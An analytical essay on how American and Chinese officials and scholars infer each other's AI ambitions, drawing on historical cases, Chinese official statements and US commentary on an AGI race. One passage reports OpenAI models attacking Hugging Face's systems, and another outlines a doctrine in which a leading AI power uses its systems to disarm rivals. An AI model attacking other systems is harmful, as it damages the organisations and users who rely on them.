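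A rival can infer the most from a threat attached to a particular demand. The 2025 Action Plan's proposal to use tariffs against allies that undercut American export controls is a fairly good example. Washington could expect allies to resent the proposal, and perhaps to look for other suppliers, so publishing it anyway is some evidence that Washington cares about the controls.

The argument works less well for a general aim such as dominance. It requires the speaker to foresee the foreign reaction and to mind it. But the plan was also meant to please American companies and voters, and a gain at home could easily outweigh some extra suspicion in Beijing. American officials may not have thought about that suspicion at all, given Jervis's warning that states underestimate how much they menace others. Declaring the aim also does the speaker less harm once a rivalry is well under way, because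 a country that is already building its own chips as fast as it can won't go much faster in response to one more speech.

### Signals and indices

Intelligence analysts would prefer evidence that a rival can't manipulate. Robert Jervis tried to describe such evidence in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on how people present themselves to others. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile in a political science journal, the book distinguished signals, which a state can send easily, from indices, which are too hard to fake or too closely tied to what the state is.

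A document that declares a national aim may be partly an index (evidence that is hard to fake) as well as a signal. If China's State Council had filled its 2017 plan with false priorities to mislead foreigners, it would also have misled the officials who had to spend the money. The plan is therefore fairly reliable about where resources would go. It is much less reliable about what China would do with a lead, because provincial governors didn't need to know that to build technology parks.

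Even an index is useful only to someone with a theory about what it indicates. Some officials believe that governments start foreign quarrels to distract their people from trouble at home. They will treat riots in a rival's cities as a warning of aggression, and one that the rival is unlikely to have staged. Colleagues who reject the theory won't read the riots as a warning. Similarly, a subsidy for domestic AI chips may look like preparation for war to an analyst who thinks that states seek self-sufficiency before they attack, and like ordinary prudence to one who sees it as a response to American export controls.

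### What officials have actually relied on

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines how governments judged their adversaries' intentions in three cases: Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration's view of the Soviet Union during Reagan's second term. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials.

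The study tested two established theories against a new one. In the first, observers infer an adversary's intentions from its costly actions, such as withdrawing from a foreign war. In the second, they infer them from changes in its military strength. Yarhi-Milo proposed that attention is selective, so that leaders notice what is vivid and what fits their expectations, especially their impressions of foreign leaders they have met, while intelligence services concentrate on what they are best at measuring, usually weapons. The records fitted this third theory best.

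Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior civil servant at the Foreign Office, was the British official who took Germany's declared aims most seriously. In April 1934 he urged his colleagues to "listen to the Germans themselves—beginning with the official ones", and said that they were giving more specific warnings than Britain had received before 1914. By mid-1934 he had concluded that Hitler meant to overturn the existing order in Eastern Europe. He based this on the German statements, Hitler's writings, Germany's past conduct and the militarisation of its society.

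Neville Chamberlain gave more weight to what Hitler told him in person than to Hitler's past conduct. After they met in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some of his ministers pointed to promises Hitler had already broken, but Chamberlain held to his view until March 1939, when Germany invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, breaking an assurance Hitler had given him personally.

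Both men relied on words, but Vansittart's evidence was much stronger, even though Hitler gave up no more to produce it. A peaceful Germany would have been quite unlikely to publish what Vansittart was reading, while any German government, peaceful or not, would have assured a visiting prime minister that its aims were limited. This doesn't make every alarming document a reliable warning. Vansittart could also compare the statements with several years of German conduct, and talk of leading in AI is far more common among peaceful governments than talk like Hitler's.

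Carter's advisers disagreed for three years about what Soviet actions meant. When Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia in 1978, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought the move was part of a larger design, but the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought Moscow was exploiting an opportunity. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 convinced Carter that Soviet aims were expansionist. The scale of the invasion influenced him, as did his belief that he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna six months earlier. Vance called the invasion an aberration and thought its main motive was defensive.

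Under Reagan the evidence pointed the other way. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted lopsided cuts in medium-range missiles, began withdrawing from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections. By mid-1988 Reagan had decided that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era, and he often cited the trust that had grown over four summit meetings. But Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary until 1987, wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal meant that Moscow had given up its long-term aggressive aims.

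Yarhi-Milo presents stubbornness like Weinberger's as a problem for Bayesian accounts, in which contrary evidence should at least lower a person's confidence. But Weinberger could follow Bayes' rule and still not change his mind if he thought that a scheming Soviet leader would make the same concessions as a sincere one. Anyone can make this assumption about any evidence, though, so a planner who always explains reassuring conduct as a trick can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and never learn from that conduct.

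The intelligence services mostly counted weapons. In April 1938 Britain's Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, a little over two years after the war began. American agencies did not revise their joint view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan had revised his. Yarhi-Milo also found that the American estimates were circular. Analysts relied on assumptions about Soviet intentions to project future Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from the projection. An analyst of AI could easily do the same by assuming that China is hostile, counting its unexplained data centres as military on that basis, and then citing their number as proof of hostility.

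Yarhi-Milo did not ask whether the observers were right. She studied only observers who worked for Western democracies, because other governments' archives are not open enough, so her study offers no direct evidence about how Chinese leaders read American documents. The case of the British Chiefs of Staff is a weak test of the theory about intelligence services, since political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job.

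If the pattern holds for AI, American agencies will judge China mainly by its chips and models, while Trump will judge it largely by his meetings with Xi. The wording of the 2017 plan may then matter less to either than a close reader would expect. Officials with a settled view of China could still quote whichever passages supported that view.

### Whether intentions can be known

Sebastian Rosato of the University of Notre Dame thinks great powers can almost never be confident about each other's intentions. His policy brief for the journal *International Security*, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), defines intentions as plans about threatening or using force over the medium to long term. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know such plans, and they can lie about them. An aggressor may pose as peaceful to lull its victims, and a peaceful state may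 pose as aggressive to deter attack. In the Bayesian example, both kinds of deception make the two types of state sound more alike, so their statements become less informative.

Under this definition, AI dominance is a goal rather than an intention, and Rosato argues that a rival can infer little about a state's intentions from its goals. A state that wants only to be safe may pursue safety peacefully, or may decide to eliminate its rivals. *Understanding the Challenge of China's Rise*, a review of research in English and Chinese, likewise calls for a definition of intentions that separates them from aspirations, motives and goals. A planner may have good evidence that China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 and still not know whether China would use that lead to coerce anyone.

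Rosato is no more hopeful about indirect evidence. He writes that states rarely make large arms cuts because these would leave them vulnerable, and that major security institutions have not punished great powers that break the rules. In *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his 2021 book, he also rejects declarations as a guide and denies that several weak clues add up to a dependable one. Under Bayes' rule, weak clues do add up if they are independent. But a single government can control its speeches, its treaties and much of its visible spending, so a planner who treats them as independent may count the same deception several times.

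Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied to Rosato in the same journal, in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015). Yarhi-Milo summarises some of their other work, which gives grounds for a more hopeful view. Glaser argues that a military build-up can change a rival's beliefs about a state's motives, and that arms control can reassure when the parties can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Haas found that most US leaders accepted Gorbachev's commitment to liberal reform as genuine only after he proposed major democratic institutions, and that greater tolerance and respect for human rights had not been enough to convince them.

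The end of the Cold War is a hard case for both sides. Rosato's book *Intentions in Great Power Politics* argues that Washington and Moscow remained acutely uncertain about each other from 1985 to 1990. That fits the American intelligence agencies, but not Reagan in 1988. His change of mind shows that a leader can come to trust a rival, but not that the trust was well founded, since Chamberlain had judged Hitler in much the same way.

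Rosato seems right that certainty is out of reach, especially about the future. But a planner can use evidence that falls well short of certainty. A planner who puts the probability that a rival is expansionist at 0.43 may sensibly give different advice from one who puts it at 0.11. Rosato could answer that even 0.11 is too high if a mistake would be fatal. That disagreement would be about how much risk to accept, and reading the rival's documents more closely would not settle it.

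A recent dispute about China shows how much a careful reader can infer from official statements. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) examines 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, focusing on phrases such as "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". It concludes that China is a status quo power with enduring, limited aims that mainly concern its borders, sovereignty and foreign economic relations.

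Several scholars objected in letters to the journal, collected in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026). Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argued that counting a term such as "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses to attack Washington. Searching the 2017 plan for America's name, for instance, would miss its passage on rivalry between states. Xi's denials that China intends to replace the United States also reveal little, however often he repeats them, because an expansionist China and a contented one would both make them.

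Another objection in the letters would hold even if the counting were perfect. China's goals may have stayed the same, but it has acted faster and taken more risks as its capabilities have grown, including in clashes with its neighbours. The same could happen with AI. China set its 2030 goal when, by its own account, it was still behind. If it catches up, a planner might have to expect different behaviour even if China's documents still state the same goal.

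## How Chinese officials and scholars read American aims

China's archives are closed, so nobody outside the leadership knows what Xi Jinping's advisers told him about the 2025 Action Plan. Outsiders rely on what Chinese officials, scholars and commentators say in public, and each group has its own reasons for speaking.

Statements by ministers, ambassadors and spokespeople show which complaints the government has chosen to put on record, whether or not it believes them privately. Scholars at policy institutes have more room to explain how they infer American intentions from American documents, but they don't speak for the government and they publish within limits it sets. Commentators in the nationalist press write for patriotic readers, so their articles mostly show which suspicions are popular and which the censors allow, and officials may share none of them.

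### What officials object to

Premier Li Qiang spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published the Action Plan. Li feared that a handful of states and firms would keep the technology to themselves, which he called an "exclusive game". He counted scarce chips and limits on the movement of skilled people among the obstacles, according to Cyprus Mail's *China's premier Li proposes global AI cooperation organisation* (2025). He did not name the United States. Semafor's *China unveils its own AI action plan* (2025) discussed the speech alongside the American plan and quoted an analyst who thought that two camps were forming.

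Li's speech was probably not a reply to what the White House had published three days earlier. The conference takes place every year, and Li used it to propose a new international organisation, which a government is unlikely to think up in three days. His complaint about chips fits the American controls that had been in force since October 2022.

Xi opened the conference himself a year later. In the official English version, Xi's *Full text* (2026), he said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He called on governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. Xi did not name the United States either, but AP's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026) connects the remark, surely correctly, to American restrictions on technology.

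Xi's point about security is close to Herz's security dilemma, because it concerns how one country's precautions affect everyone else. Beijing could make the same complaint even if it believed Washington was acting out of fear. News reports can easily confuse this complaint with an objection to dominance. AP paraphrases Xi as saying that no single nation should dominate AI, but the official translation doesn't mention dominance.

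The Foreign Ministry's remarks depend heavily on what reporters ask. In June 2026, asked about the global AI race, the spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should not be "owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). China is a major country too, so Mao was not accusing anyone in particular. The ministry had been much sharper in April, when a reporter raised American accusations about the intellectual property of AI laboratories. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the claims groundless and urged Washington to stop "technological coercion", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

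Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, has said more than either spokesperson, often in metaphors. At a security conference in Aspen, Colorado, in July 2023, he said that China would definitely respond if the United States tried to erect a "silicon curtain" with new measures such as investment restrictions. Asia Business Daily's *Zhong "Wants to Say Goodbye to Silicon Curtain"* also reports that he complained that Washington was rallying its allies to encircle China.

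By May 2026 Xie's tone was milder. He told the American magazine *Newsweek*, in an interview summarised by CGTN (2026), that it was "only natural" for the two leading AI countries to compete, but that the world did not want an iron curtain in AI, attempts at "technological enclosure" or a Star Wars-style rivalry. Like export controls, iron curtains and enclosure are barriers. An iron curtain divides the world into blocs, and enclosure fences off something that others could use.

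Xie gave *Newsweek* another interview at the end of September, after Xi's visit to Washington. He said relations "should be a race of catching up with one another", not a wrestling match that one side loses, according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). Xie accepts the idea of a race but objects to the idea of winning it, which is about as close as any Chinese official has come to answering the title of the American plan, "Winning the Race".

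Xie also disputed the American case for closing off technology. In July 2026, OpenAI models had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a Chinese open-weight model had helped to stop them. Xie cited this as proof that openness does not create insecurity. One incident can't prove that, but he could use it to argue that American restrictions fail on the security grounds given for them.

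In June 2026, *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, accused "some people" in the United States of a "zero-sum mentality" and of turning AI into a weapon through investment restrictions, chip export controls and curbs on cloud computing (Tian, 2026, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). The list contains only American measures, with no quotation from an American plan. The phrase "some people" also leaves Trump out of the accusation, which was useful because China's leader had just agreed to start an AI dialogue with him.

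### Cai Cuihong on three administrations

*The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, Guancha.cn's August 2026 interview with Cai Cuihong, gives one of the clearest Chinese accounts of how American aims have changed. Cai is a professor of American studies at Fudan University and deputy director of its centre on AI governance.

Cai says Washington restricted particular companies and transactions in Trump's first term. It put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. Cai thinks the 2019 American AI Initiative was meant to preserve American leadership in general rather than to target China specifically, partly because large AI models did not yet exist. More importantly, officials had begun to treat Chinese technology as a security problem as well as a trade problem.

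The Biden administration then focused on what determines how capable a country's AI can become. Its controls covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and in 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need) and more software tools. Officials called this policy "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few critical technologies. Cai objects that the controls kept expanding to cover more technologies.

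She argues that under Trump's second administration the United States has moved towards "contesting dominance over the global AI ecosystem". Her evidence is the Action Plan's proposal to export complete American AI systems to allies and partners, rather than its use of the word "dominance". She also warns that Trump's cancellation of some of Biden's AI orders did not soften American policy towards China.

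Washington kept restricting inputs after the export drive began. The November 2026 rule on American chips in foreign data centres, issued three months after the interview, limits access to computing power, as Biden's controls did. Washington seems to have added each new method to the earlier ones.

Cai's inference about the latest stage is also weaker than her account of the earlier ones. A country that sells AI to willing customers may only be seeking AI leadership. To show that it wants dominance, she would need evidence that it intends to make customers unable to leave. She could have cited the plan's threat of tariffs against allies that undercut American controls, but she doesn't mention it in the interview. Her worry closely resembles the one the two House chairmen have about Chinese open-weight models.

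She is more careful about American politics. She describes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies as preoccupied with worst cases, while the Commerce Department also has to consider whether restrictions will make American firms lose markets. Among companies, she contrasts Nvidia, which wants to keep selling all but its most advanced chips to China, with the AI developer Anthropic, which supports strict controls. In her view, Americans firmly agree that China is the main competitor, and their disputes are about how to compete and how much to sacrifice in doing so.

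Cai also recognises that Americans use China in arguments against each other. When Utah residents opposed a new data centre, someone linked their groups to China, then conceded there was no evidence of a link. A Chinese reader who knows this is less likely to mistake every American statement about China for a message to Beijing.

### What Fudan's researchers made of "we are in the lead"

Around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". Zhang Ao, Yu Yue and Li Ziyi, research assistants at the same Fudan University centre, argued that he was presenting the talks as a sign of American confidence rather than weakness.

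The Fudan researchers also noted that Bessent had called the two countries "the two AI superpowers", and concluded that Washington was publicly treating China as a peer for the first time. Bessent did make both remarks, and a negotiator might well want to sound superior at home and respectful abroad. But he was speaking to CNBC, an American business channel, and the researchers say little about what he might have wanted American viewers to hear.

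They were more interested in Bessent's remark that the United States would put American best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". They read this as an ambition to set global norms, with effects that could reach as far as the European Union. The inference is reasonable, since Bessent came close to saying so, and a rival learns more from this remark than from a claim to be ahead.

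The researchers then checked the lead against figures from Stanford University's AI Index. In March 2026 the best American model outscored the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on Arena, a ranking based on which answers users prefer. American companies released 50 notable models in 2025, and Chinese companies released 30. Private investment in AI was about 23 times larger in the United States, although Cai points out that this figure leaves out Chinese public spending. The researchers concluded that Washington feared a Chinese OpenAI less than it feared China finding its own way to spread AI through industry at scale. That may be right, but they infer it mainly from what they think China does well.

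### Xiao Qian and the language of winning

Of these scholars, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University puts the most weight on American wording. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao argues that American officials first described AI as a general-purpose technology, then as a core technology of national competition, and finally as a national security priority. Xiao takes the phrase "winning the AI race" in official documents as evidence that Washington had made AI part of its geopolitical rivalry. Scholars call this "securitization", or treating a subject as a matter of security and so justifying measures that would otherwise look excessive.

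Xiao's inference is modest, since fear might lead a government to treat AI as a security matter as readily as aggression would. She reports the suspicion of containment as a common Chinese belief, without offering separate proof. She is also even-handed, writing that Washington increasingly sees Chinese AI as a systemic challenge.

She adds a reason why American reassurance may fail. In Western thinking about security, she writes, governments build trust gradually through rules and transparency, whereas in China's diplomatic culture trust is more often a condition for starting to cooperate. If she is right, Chinese officials may see an American offer of joint rules as a risk while the chip restrictions continue. But this is a broad generalisation, and China and the United States held government talks on AI in 2024 despite little trust on either side.

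### Louder voices

Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, told a meeting in Malaysia in September 2026 that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI", and suggested that China's control of rare earths could limit the American military's use of AI. He also expected China's open-source models to help the country challenge American dominance.

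Gao's sentence and Trump's call for unchallenged dominance are incompatible if taken literally. But Gao is not an official, and the speeches and briefings by Li, Xi, Mao and Xie contain nothing so absolute. ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) nevertheless attributes the warning to "China" in its headline. An American official who saw only the headline would mistake a think-tank speaker's opinion for a declared aim of the Chinese government.

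Later that month, Americans were arguing about whether to slow AI development. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), which the Russian state outlet Sputnik published under the name of the Chinese nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, reports that Chinese experts believed both sides were trying to contain China and preserve American technological hegemony.

The suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic, which talks about AI safety more than most companies, has also called for tighter limits on China's access to chips. But if these experts read both racing ahead and slowing down as hostile, they can learn little about American aims from American conduct, just as Caspar Weinberger learned little from Soviet concessions.

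Coverage in *Global Times* varies. *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026), its report on Mao Ning's June remarks, blames "Western media hype" for the talk of rivalry. It also quotes Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese institute for AI strategy, who says Chinese and American companies still work together on models, robotics and open-source software.

### What 140 military articles show

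*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, by the political scientist Jinghan Zeng, examines what Chinese defence specialists tell each other. Zeng searched CNKI, China's largest academic database, for articles with both 智能 ("intelligent", which is also part of the Chinese term for AI) and 军事 ("military") in the title. He found 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022, totalling more than 800,000 characters. The writers were mainly military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics.

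Zeng reviewed every article, then used a text-analysis program to count words and find which appeared most often next to "USA". He does not set out a scheme for classifying articles as hostile, admiring or neutral. The counts therefore measure attention, while his conclusions about attitudes depend on his own reading and the passages he quotes.

Ninety of the 140 articles in the sample mention the United States, and its name appears more often than those of all other countries combined. Chinese authors wrote little about military AI until 2015. Interest then grew quickly, after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset Strategy" in late 2014, a plan to keep America's military edge through new technology. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. The most cited article is about the program and its possible military uses.

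These writers mostly thought the United States wanted to stay ahead. Wang Li, who worked for the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the leading military powers, notably the United States, were trying to widen the gap with potential opponents. Others believed the Third Offset was meant to strengthen American deterrence or preserve the American lead over China and Russia. None of the passages that Zeng quotes predicts an American attack. But Wang warned that "being backward means being under the control of others", so for him an American lead was dangerous whatever the United States planned to do with it.

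The Chinese writers were pessimistic about their country's position. They described its military AI as lagging, and some thought that it trailed Israel and Russia as well as the United States in practical use. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University feared that a country that fell behind in military AI might never recover, because it might not have time to catch up during a war. The writers generally wanted to catch up with the United States and said little about overtaking it. Many admired the Americans and wanted to copy them. A few were sceptical of military AI altogether. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that adopting AI hastily could bring the Chinese military "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

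Zeng believes that American documents influenced Chinese policy. The White House published two reports on AI in 2016, which many Chinese strategists took as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy. China issued its own plan in July 2017. If Zeng is right, a declared American aim helped produce a Chinese one, as much by setting an example as by causing alarm. This can't be the whole explanation, since China's government had already published a three-year AI plan in May 2016, months before the White House reports.

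The sample has other limits. People who write articles about military AI tend to believe in it, and engineers who say China urgently needs more research may want to do that research themselves. The search missed articles whose titles use other terms, such as "unmanned" or "autonomous", and could not include secret documents. Zeng says the articles do not represent the military's official position. They also stop in 2022, so they can't show how Chinese officers read the Action Plan or reacted to most of the chip controls.

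### Words or chips?

Xie's tone in interviews seems to have followed the state of relations more than the language of American plans, which suggests that official American wording is not the main source of Chinese alarm. He threatened a response in 2023, when Biden was president and the declared aim was a large lead. In 2026, the year after Washington adopted the word "dominance", he called competition natural. By then Xi and Trump had spoken by telephone five times in little more than a year and had met in South Korea, and Xie was preparing for the next summit.

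The official complaint changed more in tone than in substance. Li mentioned chips, *People's Daily* listed three kinds of restriction, and Xie objected to curtains and fences in both years. The Fudan researchers also treat restrictions as better evidence than speeches, and call chips the most easily verified test of either side's sincerity.

Zeng's articles show that words can alarm people even without chip controls. Wang was worried about American intentions in 2017, five years before the main controls, because of what he read in published strategies and research plans. But the Third Offset was a specific military programme, and a rival can learn much more from that than from a general promise to lead the world.

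Declared aims may now matter most as explanations for restrictions, because nobody can tell from a chip ban alone whether fear or ambition motivated it. A Chinese analyst looking for the motive could turn to Jake Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead, made three weeks before the main chip controls. The analyst would have had good reason to conclude that Washington wanted to hold China back, but could not have learned why from Sullivan's words. Because his call and the controls came so close together, nobody can cleanly separate their effects on Chinese opinion.

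Chinese readers also disagree about American motives and the effect of American pressure. The Fudan researchers read Bessent's claim to lead as a sign of confidence, whereas the experts quoted by Sputnik think American policy comes from anxiety about China. Gao expects China to defeat any bid for dominance. Cai says restrictions might push China to develop its own technology, but could also entrench its lag if companies merely duplicate each other's work or settle for inferior substitutes.

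### Who these views are for

Much of this material is aimed at foreign audiences. Xie spoke to *Newsweek*, Xiao's essay appeared in English, and the Fudan centre translates its work. Beijing wants foreigners to believe American restrictions are unfair, so it would probably say so whether or not its leaders were worried about American intentions.

Chinese officials may also be addressing countries other than the United States. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina thinks Xi's 2026 speech, which offered training and AI projects to developing countries, was not aimed at policymakers in Washington. In the same discussion, Kendra Schaefer sees the new Shanghai-based AI organisation as a way to draw those countries towards Chinese technology. A government promoting its own technology abroad has an obvious reason to describe the American alternative as open only to a select group.

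One way to test for this is to compare what Beijing tells foreigners with what it tells its own citizens. Xie spoke to American business leaders in June 2026, and the news site Sina soon carried the Chinese embassy's account of the speech to Chinese readers. The account includes the same references to an iron curtain and Star Wars, and for enclosure it uses 跑马圈地, an idiom for claiming land by riding round it. In a *People's Daily* article, translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Xie Feng*, he told domestic readers that zero-sum thinking turns every issue into a gladiatorial fight to the death. Cai's interview and the Fudan analysis also appeared in Chinese.

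Beijing seems to be telling foreigners and its own people the same story. That does not prove it is sincere, because governments also try to persuade their own citizens. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that Xi used to make his most substantial remarks on AI in study sessions of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, and that outsiders saw only summaries.

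The objection applies less to Zeng's articles, which Chinese officers and engineers wrote in Chinese for specialist journals. The writers often admitted that China was behind, which they would have been unlikely to do if they were trying to impress foreigners. The articles are good evidence that some people in the defence establishment were worried about an American lead before 2022, but not that Xi shared the worry.

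China's chip purchases may be better evidence of its leaders' views than their speeches are. Chinese companies could use more Nvidia chips, yet few have arrived, and the Fudan researchers say China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it regards as unreliable. Going without good chips holds back Chinese companies, which suggests that the distrust is real. But it also protects Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor, so Beijing might accept the disadvantage even if it trusted Washington more than it says.

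## How American officials and analysts read Chinese and Russian aims

China publishes its plans but keeps its leaders' deliberations secret, so Americans who want to know its aims work largely from official texts. The most influential text on AI has been the 2017 plan, which many Americans first encountered through someone else's summary.

### The 2017 plan in Washington

Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, summarised China's AI plan at a Washington conference in November 2017. He said that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030, and that the Chinese government had said so. His account of the 2020 goal was fair, but the plan's 2025 goal covered only some technologies and applications, and the plan did not use the word "dominate" for its 2030 goal. Schmidt also presented the plan's targets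 as predictions.

Defence contractors responded just as fast. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes a sponsored piece in *The Atlantic* by the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS. The piece presented the contest with China as at least as consequential as the space race.

Schmidt went on to chair the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise it and the president. In its 2021 final report, the commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", and took seriously a Chinese ambition to overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade. That is a reasonable inference from the 2017 plan, though the text doesn't require it. The commission recommended a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking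 equipment. Jason Matheny, who worked at the commission, was later among the officials whose work led to the October 2022 export controls, according to *Wired* reporting cited by Transformer.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, some of Biden's officials became more worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They thought that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief the "dominance doctrine" and sets out its steps. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, so the leader advances faster and the gap widens. The leader then uses its systems to invent weapons, until it can disarm its rivals with little loss or risk to itself.

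An official who believes that coming second means permanent subjection will see even a 5 per cent chance that China is trying to build AGI as a reason to hurry. A closer reading of Chinese documents is unlikely to change that official's advice.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another body that advises Congress, called in its 2024 report for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The recommendation defines AGI and proposes long-term contracts for AI companies, but it cites no Chinese plan to build AGI, and the 2017 plan's targets would have been weak evidence of one.

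Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also bases his case mainly on what China could do with a lead in AI. He has warned that it "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay he favoured an "entente", in which allied democracies scale up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips, then offer other countries a share of the benefits. His argument depends on China's political system and the power of the technology, so it would still apply if the State Council had never considered AGI.

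Trump's advisers have been less united about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who helped write the 2025 Action Plan, defined winning as a world that runs on American rather than Chinese technology. By that definition, China is a threat if it sells or gives away enough software, even if it never builds AGI.

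The two House chairmen read Chinese open-weight models this way in November 2026. The Huawei precedent they cite shows what can happen when customers adopt cheap Chinese products, but it is weak evidence of a state strategy. Companies also give models away to attract developers or undercut competitors, and Sacks recommends that America, too, try to get everyone using its technology. The chairmen may be right about the danger of dependence, but to show that dependence was the purpose, they would need more evidence, such as instructions from Beijing to the companies.

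### Putin's lesson for schoolchildren

The most quoted sentence about AI and world power comes from Vladimir Putin. In a televised lesson on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, he told pupils from Yaroslavl that AI brought enormous opportunities and threats that were hard to predict, and that whoever became the leader in it would become the ruler of the world.

Putin then said it would be very undesirable for anyone to have a monopoly on AI, and that if Russia became a leader in the field it would share its knowledge with the world, as it had with nuclear technology. Foreign headlines mostly left this out. Within days Elon Musk shared the story and wrote that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.

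In that sentence, Putin predicted what a leader in AI would gain. He did not say that Russia intended to be that leader. He could have said the same thing to children whether he feared American AI or hoped to conquer his neighbours. His listeners could reasonably infer only that he thought AI mattered a great deal.

Russian policy was more modest than Putin's remark. He approved a national AI strategy in October 2019, more than two years after China's plan. It described Russia as having the potential to become one of the international leaders in AI. Russia has good mathematicians and programmers, and companies such as Yandex and Sberbank have built their own language models, but none has led the field. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western sanctions made advanced chips harder to buy, and many technology workers left the country.

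Americans still grouped China and Russia together. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, has argued that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Russian dominance of AI was implausible. Russia attacked Ukraine with missiles, artillery and tanks, and anyone who had judged the threat to its neighbours by its progress in AI would have badly underestimated it.

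### A long plan or limited aims

The arguments about AI are part of a larger one about whether China wants to replace the United States as the leading power. In *The Long Game*, Rush Doshi (2021) argues that it does. He later helped direct China policy on Biden's National Security Council, so his view has mattered in practice.

His evidence is a database of party documents, together with senior officials' memoirs, biographies and daily records, which he gathered from libraries, bookshops in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and Chinese e-commerce sites. He follows the formulas the Party uses to settle policy internally, and looks for the reason when one changes. The most important is the "line", followed by the "guideline" and then the "policy". He does not claim to have found a master plan, and he criticises an earlier bestseller for overstating its case that China had followed a secret one since 1949.

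Texts alone would not satisfy him. To conclude that a state has a grand strategy, Doshi wants to find the ideas in authoritative documents, institutions capable of coordinating them, and behaviour that fits. He finds all three in China, in three periods:

- **1989–2008:** The Tiananmen Square massacre, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse convinced Beijing that the United States was its main threat. It tried to blunt American power in Asia. The navy put off buying aircraft carriers, for instance, and invested in mines, submarines and anti-ship missiles.
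- **2008–2016:** The global financial crisis made America look weaker. China began to build an order of its own in the region, with carriers, overseas bases and a new development bank.
- **From 2016:** Britain's vote to leave the European Union and Trump's election suggested that the West was in retreat. Xi began to speak of "great changes unseen in a century", and China set out to displace the United States globally by 2049.

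Doshi places AI in the third period. He expects China to seize the "commanding heights" of a new industrial revolution in technologies from AI to quantum computing. The 2017 plan uses the same metaphor.

In much of the first period, China looks like a security-seeking state. By Doshi's own account, it joined regional organisations partly because it feared that Washington would turn them into an Asian NATO. The claim that China is expansionist depends more on the second and third periods, and the third was only about five years old when he wrote. In his theory, Chinese strategy also depends on how strong and threatening the United States looks to Beijing. If he is right, a party text from 2017 is a poor guide to what China will want after a decade of American chip controls.

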